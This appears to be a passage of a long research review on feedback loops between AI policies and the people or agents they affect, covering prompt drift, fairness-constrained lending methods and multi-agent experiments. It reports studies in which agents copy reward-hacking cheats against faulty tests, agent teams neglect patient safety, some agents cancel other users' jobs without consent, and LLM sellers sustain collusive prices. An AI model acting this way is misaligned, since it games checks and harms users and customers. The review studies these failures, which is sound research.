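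These experiments measured beliefs, confidence, intentions and decisions, mostly within a single session. A user who leaves a chat more certain that she was right about a quarrel has changed much less than Bob did, and the change may fade by the next day.

### Whether the loop has closed

In the full cycle, users' feedback changes the model, the changed model changes its users, and their new feedback changes the next model. The GPT-4o update shows the first step in a real product, and the experiments on flattery show that a model can affect people's judgment. None of these studies followed the same users and model through the whole cycle.

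If users steer a model and the model changes them in turn, their prompts might change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares English prompts from different periods in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Prompts from different periods had an average similarity score of 0.54, compared with 0.96 between random samples of the prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format. An early example asks for sentences containing the word "impartial", while a later one sets out detailed rules for writing prompts for an image generator.

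Seegmiller and Preum tested whether this drift matters by comparing models trained on older prompts with models whose training data ran up to the period of the test. Another language model judged the answers. The models with older data had a real but modest disadvantage, losing 44% of the comparisons, winning 37% and tying the rest. They tended to do worse the older their data were. The paper's headline average loss rate of 73% also includes tests across regions and groups of users, where the models lost about 88% of comparisons. Those tests measure how much users differ from one another rather than how much they change.

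The drift could have many causes. People may have learned what the models could do, but new users also joined, and image generators gave people new things to ask for. The models that Seegmiller and Preum trained can't have caused any of it, because the people who wrote the prompts never used those models. To measure how much an assistant changes its users, a company could randomly assign new users to different assistants for several months and compare what they ask for and how they rate the same set of answers. To test how users and assistants change each other, it would also have to retrain each assistant on its own users' feedback.

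## When the adapting agents are other AI systems

AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, can respond to one another within minutes, while borrowers and users may take weeks or months to respond to a policy. Some of the agents a policy interacts with may be copies of itself. Developers still mostly test a model alone, so it can pass its tests and then behave differently among other agents, even if nobody retrains it.

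### Copying a cheat

*Reward hacking* means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how it spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents either reported the fault or submitted code that failed, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

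Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time, so a developer who set the limit at 10% would have approved it. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could open a record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

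Some of that gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. But planting cheats in the record also made cheating much more common. With one accepted cheat in view, the cheating rates of three OpenAI models rose from 44% to 96% (gpt-5.6-luna), from 9% to 86% (gpt-4.1), and from 17% to 58% (gpt-5.6-terra).

The starting rate of 44% is much higher than 7% because one sentence in the team instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the lone agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. A large part of the rise in cheating therefore came from the instructions rather than from other agents.

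Even a low individual rate of cheating can start the copying. If each agent independently cheats 7% of the time, a team of 4 has a 25% chance of at least one cheat in the first round, and a team of 16 has a 69% chance.

People in Raab's lending model copy whatever has paid off, but these agents also copied what had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 cheated too. The label still mattered, since adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An accepted cheat seems to show agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, while a rejected cheat still shows them how.

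Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

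Copying also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Better alignment training may be part of the reason, though Vaid cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also become less safe without a bad example to copy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager split the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

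In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that was fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%. That alone raised the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

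Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than single agents did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from the model's capability or from a good result on a different task.

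Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each coder focused on its own module, so the team was less likely to test the whole program and notice that it missed patients. Agents that did notice were less likely to fix the problem if it lay outside their assignment. Developers usually want an agent to stay within its assignment, but here that left no agent responsible for protecting the patients.

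Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. This calculation may overstate the link, because the language model used to identify these behaviours in the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

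The attempted remedies provide better evidence. Neither telling every coder to take responsibility for safety nor having the agents review one another's work closed the gap on the sepsis task, and a group chat helped only some models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole system and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, teams came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

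The safety lead restored testing and repair, and the document seems to have made each coder more cautious. Similarly, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Claude Opus 4.1 teams writing consulting proposals above those of a single agent.

### One agent for each user

The agents in these teams worked towards shared goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a limited resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served every user. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings, and the table below shows three of them. The teams in the table could exchange messages.

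| Shared resource | Measure of success | Claude Opus 5: coordinator, team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes released in time, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |

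In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator met one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

Conflict between users explains only part of this. In the computing task, many agents never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that made agents read their messages first, Opus 5 teams met the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the check.

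In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total score, so a developer who measured only the value of finished work would tend to favour agents that override other users' requests.

The coordinator also had more information than the team because it saw every request. In the clinic, when patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, the gap between coordinator and team was at most 4 points for three of the five models. Clearer instructions also helped. Opus 5 teams told to book urgent patients that day and to act on information from relatives succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions.

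### Prices that stay high

When agents adapt successfully to one another, people outside the group can suffer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market in which four sellers of similar products each pay 1 per unit. In the competitive outcome, where no seller can gain by changing its price alone, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. A seller that then cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 until the others respond. If they all match the cut, each earns 0.12.

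In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms could keep prices above the competitive level in a market with two sellers. The algorithms did not communicate, and they punished price cuts. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

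The result varies between models. When Lee gave all four sellers the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices rose above even the monopoly level. Lee also cites real-world evidence from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose when two local competitors both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

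High prices set by AI sellers can fall when the sellers differ in patience or access to data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one seller cared only about short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. It was 36% with three patient sellers and 3% with five. Lee found that mixing models from different companies did not lower prices on average. These findings are compatible because two different models may still be equally patient and see the same data.

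The way a seller deploys a model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history and set a new price every round. When agents saw summaries of their own profits and only periodically updated a range of prices, competition between them pushed prices down.

Researchers disagree about whether such high prices amount to collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that collusion requires sellers to punish anyone who undercuts them. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 gains 0.14 in one round but loses 0.12 in each later round at competitive prices, so two rounds of this punishment would more than cancel the gain.

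To test for punishment, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller to cut its price in the copy, and compared the other seller's response with what it did in the original. They applied this test to small language models they had trained by reinforcement learning against different rivals. Each model then competed with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Prices between two copies | Response to a 10% price cut | Result of the cut for the seller |
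|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near competitive | None | No clear gain or loss |
| One that copies the model's last price | Above monopoly level | None | Gains |
| One that often undercuts | Above monopoly level in most runs | Usually matches it | Loses in 4 of 9 runs |

Models trained against the last two rivals could charge the same prices and earn about the same profits, so an observer could not tell from market data alone which pair punished price cuts. None of the language models learned on its own to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, because they almost never tried one.

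Of nine pricing agents that just followed instructions, without this training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Many of the others seemed to follow rules unrelated to competition. For example, multiplying all amounts by ten changed how close most of them came to the monopoly price.

Keppo and colleagues focus on prices instead, because high prices harm customers whatever the reason for them. But the reason affects the remedy. One seller with an incentive to compete could bring prices down if nobody punishes price cuts, but that seller would soon be worse off if the others do punish them. Tran and Yu's evidence comes from a few runs with small models, so it doesn't show how often larger trained models would enforce high prices.

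### The case against designing agents in isolation

Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI research wrongly treats the environment as independent of the agent, and other agents as fixed parts of that environment. They call optimisation *self-undermining* when a change that improves performance in training makes it worse after deployment. The effect of a change, like the bank's loss after deployment, is the sum of its effect if others stay the same and the effect of their responses. The seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 gains 0.14 if its rivals keep their prices. If they all match the cut, their responses cost it 0.22, for a net loss of 0.08. A model trained on records in which rivals never responded would learn to make this cut.

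Trivedi and colleagues prove that an agent's optimisation undermines itself if other agents' responses hurt the agent and are strong enough. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't cover collusion, because rivals who respond to a seller's high price by keeping their own prices high help the seller and hurt its customers. The researchers do cite pricing algorithms as an example of the wider problem.

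Making agents take others' responses into account can make this worse. When Tran and Yu trained models against a rival that copied their last price, the models that considered future profits learned to charge monopoly prices, while those that considered only the current round undercut it until prices reached the competitive level. Trivedi and colleagues argue that predicting responses is not enough and that the people affected must also be able to challenge the outcome.

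The experiments support different parts of their argument.

| Evidence | Does training continue? | What changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Copied cheats (Vaid) | No | Instructions and other agents' work |
| Less safe teams (Srinivasan and colleagues) | No | How the team divides responsibility |
| Separate users (Paliskara and colleagues) | No | Whom each agent serves and what it knows |
| Language models told to set prices (Lee; Keppo and colleagues) | No | Past prices, which the agents themselves produced |
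| Trained pricing agents (Tran and Yu) | Yes | Rivals' behaviour during training |

Only the last row shows language models learning different policies because of the agents around them. The other rows show fixed models behaving differently in different contexts. A developer could find some of these failures without running a team, for instance by showing a single agent a record that contains an accepted cheat. But that test would not show how often such records arise, which depends on what the agents do together. In the cheating networks and the pricing experiments, the agents' own actions kept changing what they saw next, so the population's behavior shifted without any change to the models.

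Trivedi and colleagues discuss the objection that one well-aligned system may be safer than many interacting ones. The team experiments also give this objection some support, since single agents usually did better than teams on both safety and coordination. Trivedi and colleagues answer that even a single system will face people, institutions and other algorithms that adapt to it. Competing firms are also unlikely to hand their decisions to one shared agent.

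The effects of copying may not last unless the copied behaviour enters later training data. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether training on records of accepted cheats would make the change permanent. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a similar training loop in pricing, in which two sellers use the same language model and retraining changes its bias towards high prices.

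## Policies designed around the response

Retraining corrects a policy after people have responded to it. A developer can instead account for their response when choosing the next policy. Nobody knows what population every possible policy would produce, so the proposed methods work with less information. The least demanding one needs only the effects of small changes to the current policy. Others rely on a model of how people respond, or learn by trial and error over many rounds.

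### Trying small changes

The video service from the earlier example shows how much a small trial can reveal. Its policy is five degrees from equal service, in group A's favour, and 95% of group A and 61% of group B take part. Suppose the firm tries two slightly different policies on random samples of both groups and waits for people to join or leave.

| Policy | Participation, A and B | Average loss if participation stayed at 95% and 61% | Average loss after people respond | Variance of participation |
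|---|---|---|---|---|
| One degree further in A's favour | 96%, 55% | −0.561 | −0.544 | 0.042 |
| Present policy | 95%, 61% | −0.560 | −0.560 | 0.028 |
| One degree closer to equal service | 94%, 67% | −0.559 | −0.574 | 0.017 |

If the firm assumes participation won't change, favouring A slightly more looks best, so ordinary retraining shifts the policy that way. In the trial, favouring A slightly less lowers the loss and also brings the participation rates closer together.

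Constrained projected gradient, the method that Raab and colleagues propose, uses such trials to choose each new policy. Let ∇L and ∇V be the slopes of the loss and of the constraint measure once people have responded. The next policy is the θ that minimises

⟨θ, ∇L⟩ + ‖θ − θ_now‖² / 2η

subject to ⟨θ − θ_now, −∇V⟩ ≥ α(V − ε)

In the first line, the firm moves in the direction that lowers the loss, with a penalty for large steps that depends on the step size η. The second line applies when a policy's V exceeds the limit ε. It requires the step to remove at least a share α of the excess, as estimated from the slope.

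In the example, V is 0.028 and falls by about 0.0125 for each degree the firm moves towards equal service. If the limit is 0.001 and α is one half, the firm must reduce V by about 0.0137, so it must move at least 1.1 degrees. It may move further if that lowers the loss enough. Repeating such steps takes the firm to equal service, as training for the worst-served group would in this example.

Raab and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy that meets the constraint and that no small permitted change can improve. Each step lowers V until it is within the limit, and later steps lower the loss. The proof requires that the steps are small, that some policy can meet the limit, and that whenever V is above its minimum, some small change reduces it.

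The video service comes close to having a false bottom. When it serves A perfectly and has lost B, a one-degree improvement for B would raise B's participation from about 4 to 6 per million members. A trial of ordinary size would not detect this increase, so the firm has to start measuring before a group has left.

Small trials can also miss responses that spread from person to person. If a bank relaxed its threshold for a few randomly chosen members of group B, their neighbours would see hardly any change in who gets loans, so the trial would measure the effect on borrowers but miss most of the imitation that Raab's lending model is based on. To measure imitation, the bank would have to vary its policy between whole towns or neighbourhoods and wait long enough for people to copy one another.

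A policy with thousands of parameters could change in so many directions that finding an improvement takes many trials. Chen and colleagues study university applicants who choose from only a few options, and reduce the number of trials by learning from each applicant separately. They train a second model to predict which option an applicant will take, given the chance of acceptance that the policy attaches to each. The policy can then improve by following the slope of these predictions. This method requires applicants to know their chances at least roughly and the university to observe which option they took, but it doesn't require a formula for the applicants' costs.

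### Tests on census and film data

Raab's dissertation compares constrained projected gradient with ordinary retraining and with "myopic projected gradient", which accounts for how participation responds but ignores the constraint.

For the first test, Raab trained 100 classifiers on 2018 census data from Alabama to predict people's incomes, varying the weight given to people with higher and lower incomes. The simulated firm could choose any combination of the classifiers' accuracy levels, and a curve like the video service's determined how many people in each group took part. Constrained projected gradient found the best policy that met the limit on unequal participation. Myopic projected gradient got stuck at a policy that broke the limit, and retraining moved to the greatest inequality possible.

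The second test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The task was to predict from age, occupation and gender whether someone had a stronger than usual preference for mysteries over adventure films, while keeping participation equal between men and women. Reducing the loss conflicted with keeping participation equal. Constrained projected gradient stopped at the limit on unequal participation, while the other two methods exceeded it to reduce the loss further. Accounting for people's responses therefore does not ensure equal participation without an explicit constraint.

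In a third test, with three income groups, constrained projected gradient made participation less equal for a few steps before it satisfied the limit. Raab attributes this to the first step, which was too large for the slopes to be accurate. On a real service, some people might leave during those steps and never return.

The results support the method's logic more than its practicality. The classifiers came from real data, but the participation curves were invented, and Raab chose their settings to show a variety of outcomes. The simulations also left out sampling error, which would affect the slopes a real firm estimated from trials.

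### A small correction that fades

A lender that knows roughly how people respond can steer outcomes with less experimentation. In Raab's lending model, equalized odds preserves the gap between the groups, while an unconstrained lender closes it. As a compromise, Raab proposes starting from the common threshold that equalized odds requires, then moving each group's threshold a little towards what an unconstrained lender would choose. Engineers call this *feedback control* because the size of the correction depends on the remaining gap.

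The unconstrained lender's threshold, ½ ln(0.8(1 − s)/s), changes with the qualification rate s at a slope of −1/(2s(1 − s)). If θ̄ is the common threshold and κ sets the strength of the correction, the new thresholds are

θ_A = θ̄ − κ(s_A − s_B) / (2s_A(1 − s_A))

θ_B = θ̄ + κ(s_A − s_B) / (2s_B(1 − s_B))

When A is the more qualified group, its threshold falls and B's rises. If half of A and 30% of B are qualified and κ = 0.5, the formulas give thresholds of −0.11 for A and 0.33 for B, almost the same as the unconstrained thresholds of −0.11 and 0.31.

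Raab's dissertation prints the plus and minus signs the other way round, which would lower B's threshold and stop the method from working. This appears to be a mistake, since its text describes a move towards the unconstrained policy, and *Unintended Selection*, where the method first appeared, raises the threshold for the less qualified group.

| Rule | Thresholds, A and B | Qualified people approved, A and B | Next qualification rates, A and B | Gap |
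|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.09, 0.09 | 82%, 82% | 52%, 32% | 20 points |
| Correction, κ = 0.1 | 0.05, 0.14 | 83%, 81% | 51%, 33% | 18 points |
| Same correction with the printed signs | 0.13, 0.04 | 81%, 83% | 53%, 30% | 23 points |
| No constraint | −0.11, 0.31 | 87%, 75% | 46%, 38% | 8 points |

With κ = 0.1 and the right signs, the gap shrinks by about an eighth each round and falls below 2 points after about 17 rounds. The correction shrinks with it, so the two thresholds eventually become equal. The violation of equalized odds is small even at the start, when the variance of the true positive rates is about 0.0001, compared with the limit of 0.001 used in earlier examples.

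But the method starts by making loans harder to get for the group that is already behind. About 2% of group B have scores between 0.05 and 0.14, and the lender refuses them although it would approve members of A with the same scores. These people are refused loans so that the groups may be equal in later rounds, when they themselves may no longer be applying. American law is also an obstacle. Zhang and Hosoi note that it prohibits mortgage lenders from setting different approval rules based on characteristics such as race or sex. If the groups were defined by race, that would rule out both this method and the separate thresholds that demographic parity uses in Raab's model.

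A lender could instead keep to equalized odds and give up some profit. Zhang and colleagues warn that breaking a fairness rule in the short term may lead to costly lawsuits, and prove that, in their model, choosing a fair policy other than the most profitable one can raise qualification rates in the long run. In Raab's model, raising the common threshold from 0.09 to 0.3 would increase the qualified share of group A from 50% to 59% in one round and that of group B from 30% to 38%, but the gap between the groups would remain.

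Raab points out that the correction requires only qualification rates, which the lender can measure afterwards, rather than detailed knowledge of anyone's payoffs. In practice, a lender sees whether borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would have to estimate part of each rate.

Payoffs also matter, although the correction doesn't include them. In the earlier example where equalized odds kept B's qualification rate from falling to zero, B's members gain 0.34 from qualifying under the common threshold, and qualifying costs them 0.3. A correction with κ = 0.3 would cut the gain to 0.29, below the cost, so B's rate would start to fall.

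A different theory of how people respond can imply the opposite correction. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection With Positive Reinforcement*, consider admissions and hiring, where slightly favouring applicants from under-represented groups may encourage more of them to apply later. In Raab's model, by contrast, favouring B rewards its unqualified members and makes qualifying less attractive. An institution would need evidence about which response is stronger before it could choose the direction of a correction.

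### Planning over many rounds

When nobody knows how people will respond, an institution can try to learn it while making decisions. *Reinforcement learning* treats the population as a state that each new policy changes. The institution looks for a *meta-policy*, a rule π that picks the next policy θ after looking at the present population D. With H rounds, the problem is to

minimise the expected total of L(θ_t, D_t) over all rounds t

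subject to an expected total of V(θ_t, D_t) at or below a limit

The constraint now applies to the total, so the institution can accept more disparity in one round if there is less in later rounds. In Raab's lending model, the unconstrained lender approves 53% of group A and 29% of group B in the first round, which gives a variance of 0.014, 14 times the limit of 0.001. As the groups converge, the variance falls to 0.002 in the second round and below 0.0003 from the third. The average over 20 rounds is 0.0008, so the lender would meet a limit on the average, although it exceeds a per-round limit in the first two rounds.

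Wen, Bastani and Topcu had already adapted fairness rules to this setting in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2021) and tested their methods on simulated loan applicants. Raab describes two further methods, based on 2023 work with Tongxin Yin and others.

The simpler one, R-TD3, applies a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to a weighted sum of loss and disparity, (1 − t/H)L + (t/H)V. The weight moves steadily from loss to disparity. In a run of ten rounds, disparity gets 20% of the weight in round 2 and 80% in round 8. This method does not guarantee that the institution will meet its constraint.

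The other method, L-UCBFair, comes with a guarantee about *regret*, which measures in hindsight how far the institution fell short. One kind of regret compares its total loss with that of the best meta-policy, and another measures how far it exceeded the limit on disparity. With a probability chosen in advance, both grow no faster than

H² √(d³K)

times a logarithm, where K is the number of runs of H rounds each and d is the number of features that describe the population and the policy. Because of the square root, regret per run shrinks as the runs accumulate. Apart from the logarithm, four times as many runs halve the bound on regret per run.

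For lending, this may be far too slow. If a round lasts a year and a run has ten rounds, 100 runs would take a thousand years. An institution could shorten this by learning from many separate towns at once, or by training on a simulation, though the simulation would have to be accurate. The bound also allows any single round to be very unequal.

The proof assumes that, from every starting population, some meta-policy satisfies the limit by a margin. It also assumes that the institution knows a set of features in which loss, disparity and the population's next state are linear, and that these features change only gradually with the policy. A real population would satisfy the linearity assumption only approximately. In the experiments, Raab trained a neural network beforehand to find suitable features.

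Those experiments used the lending model again, with income records from an American census. The loss was the negative of the true positive rate, and the disparity was half the squared difference between the groups' approval rates. A short-sighted baseline minimised the sum of loss and disparity in each round. The groups' qualification rates moved apart under the baseline. Both reinforcement learning methods led to higher and more equal qualification rates, and to a lower average loss over time.

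Along the way, both methods allowed more unequal approval rates than the baseline. The highest disparity plotted was 0.07 for the baseline, 0.17 for L-UCBFair and 0.81 for R-TD3. The plots must use a different scale from the stated measure, which cannot exceed 0.5, but the order is clear. R-TD3 in particular treated the two groups very differently at times.

The comparison shows that planning ahead can beat short-sighted optimisation, but it is an odd test of lending. The loss doesn't penalise bad loans, so a lender that approved everyone would get the best possible score on both loss and disparity in every round. This makes the baseline's disparity puzzling. Raab also didn't include a lender under no fairness rule, which had closed the gap in the earlier simulations.

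### Constraints on the population itself

A policy that takes the response into account can have a constraint on the population instead of on its decisions. Raab defines *participation parity* as equal participation across groups and *qualification rate parity* as equal qualification rates. Neither measure is calculated from whom the policy accepts, so no policy can improve either one on a fixed population. In the lending example, the variance of the qualification rates starts at 0.010 under every rule and differs between rules only after people respond.

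| Rule | Variance of qualification rates on the present population | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Correction, κ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Equalized odds | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Demographic parity | 0.010 | 0.032 |

An auditor using this measure would notice the harm from demographic parity after one round, while approval rates would look perfect throughout. Even an institution that never tries to control the population's state therefore has a strong reason to monitor it.

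Using such a measure as a target is riskier. In Raab's model, a qualified person who is refused gets 0.5 and an unqualified one gets 0.1, so if the lender refused everyone, the odds of being qualified would grow fivefold each round. After three rounds, 99% of A and 98% of B would be qualified, but nobody would have received a loan. The lender would satisfy qualification rate parity almost perfectly while making people worse off. Participation parity also holds when nobody takes part. The loss therefore has to include how people fare, or a second constraint has to protect them.

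Sometimes no single threshold can produce the desired population, so Zhang and Hosoi also consider reducing the penalty for late payment. They find that reducing it only for the disadvantaged group can sometimes be the best choice, even for a policymaker who cares more about efficiency than equality.

Zhang and colleagues reach a compatible result. In their model, if the system can settle at only one pair of qualification rates, anything that makes a group's members more likely to become or stay qualified raises that group's long-run rate. This holds whether the lender approves or refuses them. Training and support for borrowers would therefore be a safer first step than a finely tuned threshold, because the lender doesn't need to predict how people will react to a rule. The lender still has to find support that works and someone to pay for it.

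### Experimenting on people

Raab concedes that learning from a live population is to some degree an experiment on the people affected, but prefers to call it learning from past mistakes. Raab sees the alternative as learning nothing from one's actions. This argument is persuasive for an institution that would have changed its policy anyway. A bank that retrains its model every year already exposes applicants to untested rules, and measuring their response adds little risk.

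This argument is less persuasive for methods that explore deliberately. L-UCBFair is "optimistic", which means it rates policies favourably while their results are still uncertain. This helps it learn, but a lender using it might refuse an applicant to find out what refusals do. Unlike a patient, who can usually decline to join a medical trial, a borrower may have no other lender.

Simulations avoid this problem but can't show how real people respond. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested their method only on synthetic and partly synthetic data. A method has an advantage when it is tested on data generated from the same assumptions it was designed around, and it may not have that advantage elsewhere. It would be fairer to design a method under one theory of how people respond and test it under another, as with the change of payoffs that made feedback control harmful.

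### The power to steer

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low loss after deployment. *Learning* means fitting the present population better. *Steering* means changing the population to one on which the policy has a lower loss. All the methods in this section are useful because they steer, but a company can use the same methods to make people more profitable or easier to predict.

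*Performative power* measures how much a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. It is roughly the largest average change that the platform could cause by choosing a different policy. Raab's lender has a lot of performative power, because approving everyone in group B would cut the group's qualification rate from 30% to 7% in one round, and refusing everyone would raise it to 68%. A lender with many competitors would have less, since people it refused could borrow elsewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that performative power could help in antitrust investigations of digital platforms.

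This creates a dilemma for the remedies. A small lender can't do much to equalise qualification rates, even with good intentions, but a lender large enough to do so could also steer people for its own benefit, and they would find it hard to leave. Requiring institutions to plan further ahead could increase the risk of such steering. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a longer horizon made it worthwhile for the system to convert Bob to conspiracy theories.

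Steering is easier to defend when the people affected know the target, have a say in choosing it, and can challenge or avoid the policy. A bank steers applicants openly when it tells them which debts to pay off and rewards them for doing so, but not when it secretly adjusts thresholds to produce a desired mix of borrowers, even if the result is more equal. Raab ends the dissertation by observing that societies enforce their values through power and politics, and that controlling AI will depend on these too. This is clear when a policy constrains the population's state, because somebody has to decide what kind of population to aim for.

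### Applying this to language models

Raab's experiments concern lending, income prediction and film recommendations, not language models. Constrained projected gradient would in some respects suit an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. The developer could give random samples of users slightly different versions and measure how their behaviour changes. Because most people use an assistant privately, one user's version would affect other people less than a loan affects the borrower's neighbours.

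The hard part is deciding what to measure. Users in a small trial seemed to like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, so a trial that counts only approval or continued use could estimate the wrong slope and lead the developer towards flattery more efficiently. To use V as a safeguard, the developer would need to measure an outcome that flattery makes worse, such as how many of a user's factual mistakes remain after a week, and track vulnerable users separately.

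Foresighted policy optimization, a closely related method for language models, accounts for changes in the reward model but not in the users. Extending it to users would require a long randomised comparison of assistants, like the one suggested earlier.
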